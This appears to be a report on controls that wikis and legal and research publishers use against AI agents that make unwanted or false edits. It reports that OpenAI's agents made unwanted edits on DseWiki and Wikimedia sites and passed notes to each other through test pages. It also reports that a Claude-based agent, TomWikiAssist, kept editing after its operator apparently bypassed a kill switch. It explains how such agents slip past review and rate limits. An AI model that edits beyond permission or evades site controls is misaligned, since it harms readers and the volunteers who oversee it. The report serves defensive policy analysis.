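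An off switch shortens the time between detecting a problem and stopping the agent. Wikipedia's bot policy suggests that a bot check a particular wiki page and stop if an editor changes it. Editors found a cruder switch for TomWikiAssist, the text string that triggers a safety feature in Claude. The string stopped the agent the first time but not the second, and The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. A switch that the operator can disable is useful against accidents, but a block is safer because the site controls it.

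### Review before publication

A wiki can show readers the last accepted version of a page until a trusted editor approves the next one. German Wikipedia does this for all its articles. English Wikipedia began a two-month trial in June 2010, dropped the system in 2011 and decided a year later to bring it back. By 2021, however, it was not widely used there, even on biographies of living people.

Reviewing edits before they are published is the only site control that gives a person the chance to catch a false statement before ordinary readers see it. It would delay a wrong date even if the agent had an excellent record and worked slowly. But it adds to volunteers' work, and if edits arrive faster than they can review them, good corrections wait as long as bad ones. Newcomers may also give up if their first edit doesn't appear for days. Reviewers can still miss a false statement that is hard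 to check.

Review would have done little to stop OpenAI's agents. On wikis that use it, anyone can usually open the unaccepted version from the page history, so agents could still pass notes to each other. Test pages normally have no review, and by FourWeekMBA's count, 46 of the 54 edits the Foundation listed were on test pages.

### Provenance tags

MediaWiki can tag edits automatically, as it does for WikiVault's translations, so if a tool turns out to be faulty, editors can find every edit made with it. Tagging takes no effort once a developer has set it up, but an agent that doesn't use the tool leaves no tag. Some reviewers may treat a tag as a sign of bad work, which would give honest newcomers a reason to avoid the tool and paste the text in by hand.

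### Bulk removal and faster deletion

By June 2026, English Wikipedia had a guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, under which editors can revert a whole series of an account's edits without reviewing each one. Previously, they had to justify each removal of machine-written text separately.

The guideline has three requirements. First, at least one of four conditions must hold: an administrator has blocked the account for AI use, the account has become inactive, its owner has disclosed using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or editors have approved the removal at a noticeboard. Second, if the account is actively blocked, its owner must have had enough time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion may be under way. Third, the edits must match the timing and pattern of others that editors have judged very likely to be machine-generated.

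If the account is the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting the whole page. An uninvolved administrator deletes it after five days if the case meets the requirements and nobody has objected. Anyone can restore removed text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and correct any errors. Wikipedia's presumptive removal guideline thus makes whoever wants to keep the text do the slow work of checking it, which removes much of an agent's advantage in speed.

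Bulk removal deletes accurate text along with the rest, and perhaps nobody will take the time to restore it. It also fails if editors don't know which accounts belong together, and it would have been slow on DseWiki, where the agents used thousands of names. But almost nobody else edited that site, so its host could have restored a copy from before 24 May and lost hardly anything. On a busy wiki, restoring an old copy would also delete thousands of good edits.

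In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a criterion, G15, that lets an administrator delete a page at once if it contains signs of language model use that any reasonable human review would have removed. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, an editor explained that people can generate bogus text quickly, so Wikipedia needs to be able to delete it just as quickly.

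Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the three signs: "communication intended for the user", "implausible non-existent references" and "nonsensical citations". The first covers a chatbot's remarks to the person who requested the article, such as an offer to add another section. An administrator can recognise such remarks in seconds without deciding whether the rest of the article is true.

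According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia Editors Crack Down on AI-Generated Drafts*, the criterion helped the editors who review newcomers' drafts, who had complained that machine-written submissions were overwhelming them. A newcomer who made a careless mistake loses the week they would have had to repair the page, though they can write a better page. The criterion's narrow wording protects people who merely write like a chatbot.

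That wording also lets most careful agents through. TomWikiAssist's articles seem to have cited real sources, so they probably wouldn't have qualified. Nor would most of the articles Wiki Education checked, since few had invented sources. G15 also covers only whole pages, so it can't be used to remove one false sentence from a genuine article. Ilyas Lebleu, who later blocked TomWikiAssist, said in a 404 Media interview reposted by Poliverso that the policy left Wikipedia in a better position but not a perfect one.

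### Legal databases and research repositories

Legal publishers and repositories already control who can log in, so they can separate the right to draft from the right to publish. A publisher's agent could propose marking a case "reversed", but the mark would appear only after an editor had opened the appeal decision and approved the change. In the invented case of *Marsh v. Alder Homes*, the editor could have changed "reversed" to "reversed in part". A repository could let an author's agent fill in the submission form, then ask the author to confirm the deposit with a code sent to their phone.

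Editors' time is expensive, and new decisions would reach subscribers later. The separation fails if editors approve hundreds of proposals a day without opening the decisions. A publisher could measure this by including some proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the editors approve. The repository's check fails if the agent can also read the author's messages.

Software can check an agent's changes against the original document. A publisher can compare every character of a judgment with the court's copy and block any edit that makes them differ, which takes almost no staff time. A repository can look up a journal reference in Crossref before adding it to a paper's record, which would expose a false claim that the paper had passed peer review. Neither check helps when the original is wrong, as in the Georgia divorce case, or when there is no original, as with a publisher's own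 summaries and marks.

When an error gets through, the publisher can tell readers what changed, when and why in a notice beside the text. If the correction is silent, a lawyer who relied on the earlier version has no reason to look again. Subscribers to a legal database log in, so its publisher may be able to write to everyone who opened the faulty entry, which Wikipedia can't do for its readers. Publishers and authors may dislike advertising their mistakes, and people who read a copy elsewhere won't see the notice.

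### Which control would have stopped which case

The table below shows how each control would have affected the harm by itself if it had worked as intended and the people involved had behaved as they did in reality. An operator who ignored a rule, for example, would still have ignored it. "Limited" means any useful reduction in the harm, including a faster clean-up.

| Case | Read-only access by default | Approval and trial | Rate limits | Review before publication | Identification or tags | Bulk removal or faster deletion |
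|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Missed | Limited | Missed | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki and Wikimedia sites | Prevented | Missed | Limited | Missed | Limited | Limited |
| WikiVault's review backlog | Missed | Missed | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed |
| False statements on Grokipedia | Missed | Missed | Limited | Limited | Missed | Missed |
| Invented cases in court orders | Missed | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Missed | Missed |
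| Invented references in repositories | Missed | Missed | Limited | Limited | Missed | Missed |

Read-only access would have prevented the edits that nobody wanted, but not those an operator had requested. Jacobs, for example, would have switched the restriction off. Read-only access also makes no difference when a person files or deposits text from a chatbot, as in the court and repository cases.

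A rate limit would have had to cover the whole site, rather than each account, to restrain OpenAI's agents. A site-wide limit of 20 edits a day would have cut DseWiki's busiest week from about 13,000 edits to 140, and regular users would hardly have noticed.

Review would have kept invented cases out of court orders if someone had looked up every case before the judge signed. It would do less for repositories, whose moderators rarely look up references. On Grokipedia, a human reviewer could have caught some false statements, though nobody could read all six million articles. Review would also have meant that Korean readers saw fewer unchecked translations, but the backlog would have remained.

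The approval requirement limited the TomWikiAssist incident because it gave administrators a reason to block the agent. A similar requirement couldn't have helped with Grokipedia, whose owner would have been approving its own model.

### What the law requires

The clearest legal duty in these cases comes from the EU AI Act, which requires developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. This duty doesn't include asking a wiki's permission or repairing a page, and it doesn't apply to someone who only runs an agent on another company's model, as Jacobs did.

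In September 2026, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told her that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover them and called for broader ones. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face to ask about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

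General laws on damage or unauthorised access to computers may also apply to operators, but it is unclear how a court would treat edits to a site that invites everyone to edit. Duties are clearer for court filings, where the signer is responsible for the citations whether or not an agent wrote them. Wikipedia's bot policy makes operators responsible for repairs too, but the community can enforce it only by blocking accounts and removing edits.

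### Whether agents should edit at all

Jimmy Wales thinks AI should help Wikipedia's editors but not edit articles itself. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he acknowledges that newer models invent things less often but still calls the problem "very, very bad". He suggests that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

Some evidence suggests that this division of labour can work. Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor, asked GPT-5 to look for errors in the featured article that Wikipedia displays each day. In a month it suggested 56, of which he confirmed 38, according to Bjork-James. This is a useful result because featured articles are among Wikipedia's most carefully reviewed. But if the model had made the changes itself, it would have made 18 that Bayer did not confirm. We also can't tell from one editor's month-long test how the model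 would do on obscure pages, and someone still has to check every alert.

Supporters of approved agents want to let them make some of these changes directly. At a recent North American conference of Wikipedia editors, one speaker argued for what Bjork-James describes as "releasing the bots". There are too few volunteers to maintain millions of articles, and Wikipedia already lets ClueBot NG revert vandalism even though it is sometimes wrong. An agent with a narrow task, a separate account and a record of its errors would be easier to supervise than one whose operator hides it. This argument is strongest for work such as replacing dead links, where anyone can quickly check the result, and much weaker for writing paragraphs, where errors take an hour each to check and a short trial reveals little about them.

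Supporters of a full ban argue that it would save volunteers' time. Editors could remove an agent's work without first debating its quality, and operators couldn't claim to have misunderstood a complicated set of exceptions. English Wikipedia is already close to a ban for article text, since its March 2026 rule permits only a few uses and requires a person to review them. Adair reports that Lebleu proposed the rule with both people and AI agents in mind. But a ban would also rule out harmless maintenance, and it would be no easier than an approval rule to enforce against hidden agents. It may even encourage operators to hide their agents, because an honest operator would have no way to get approval.

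The Wikimedia Foundation is more concerned with who pays for bad edits than with which edits to allow. It accepts that agents are part of the web's future, but argues that the companies that release and profit from them must help to prevent and repair the damage. At a minimum, it wants agents to identify themselves so that sites can decide how to treat them. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports that OpenAI appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings" and said it would continue to share relevant information, but this falls short of an offer to pay for repairs.

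The Foundation's argument is persuasive for OpenAI's agents because the company both built and ran them. It is less clear how much Anthropic should pay for TomWikiAssist, since Jacobs chose to send the agent to Wikipedia and stopped checking its work. Anthropic could still make its models identify themselves or ask about a site's rules before editing. But if an operator runs a freely available model on their own computer, the model's developer may be unable to see what the agent does or stop it.
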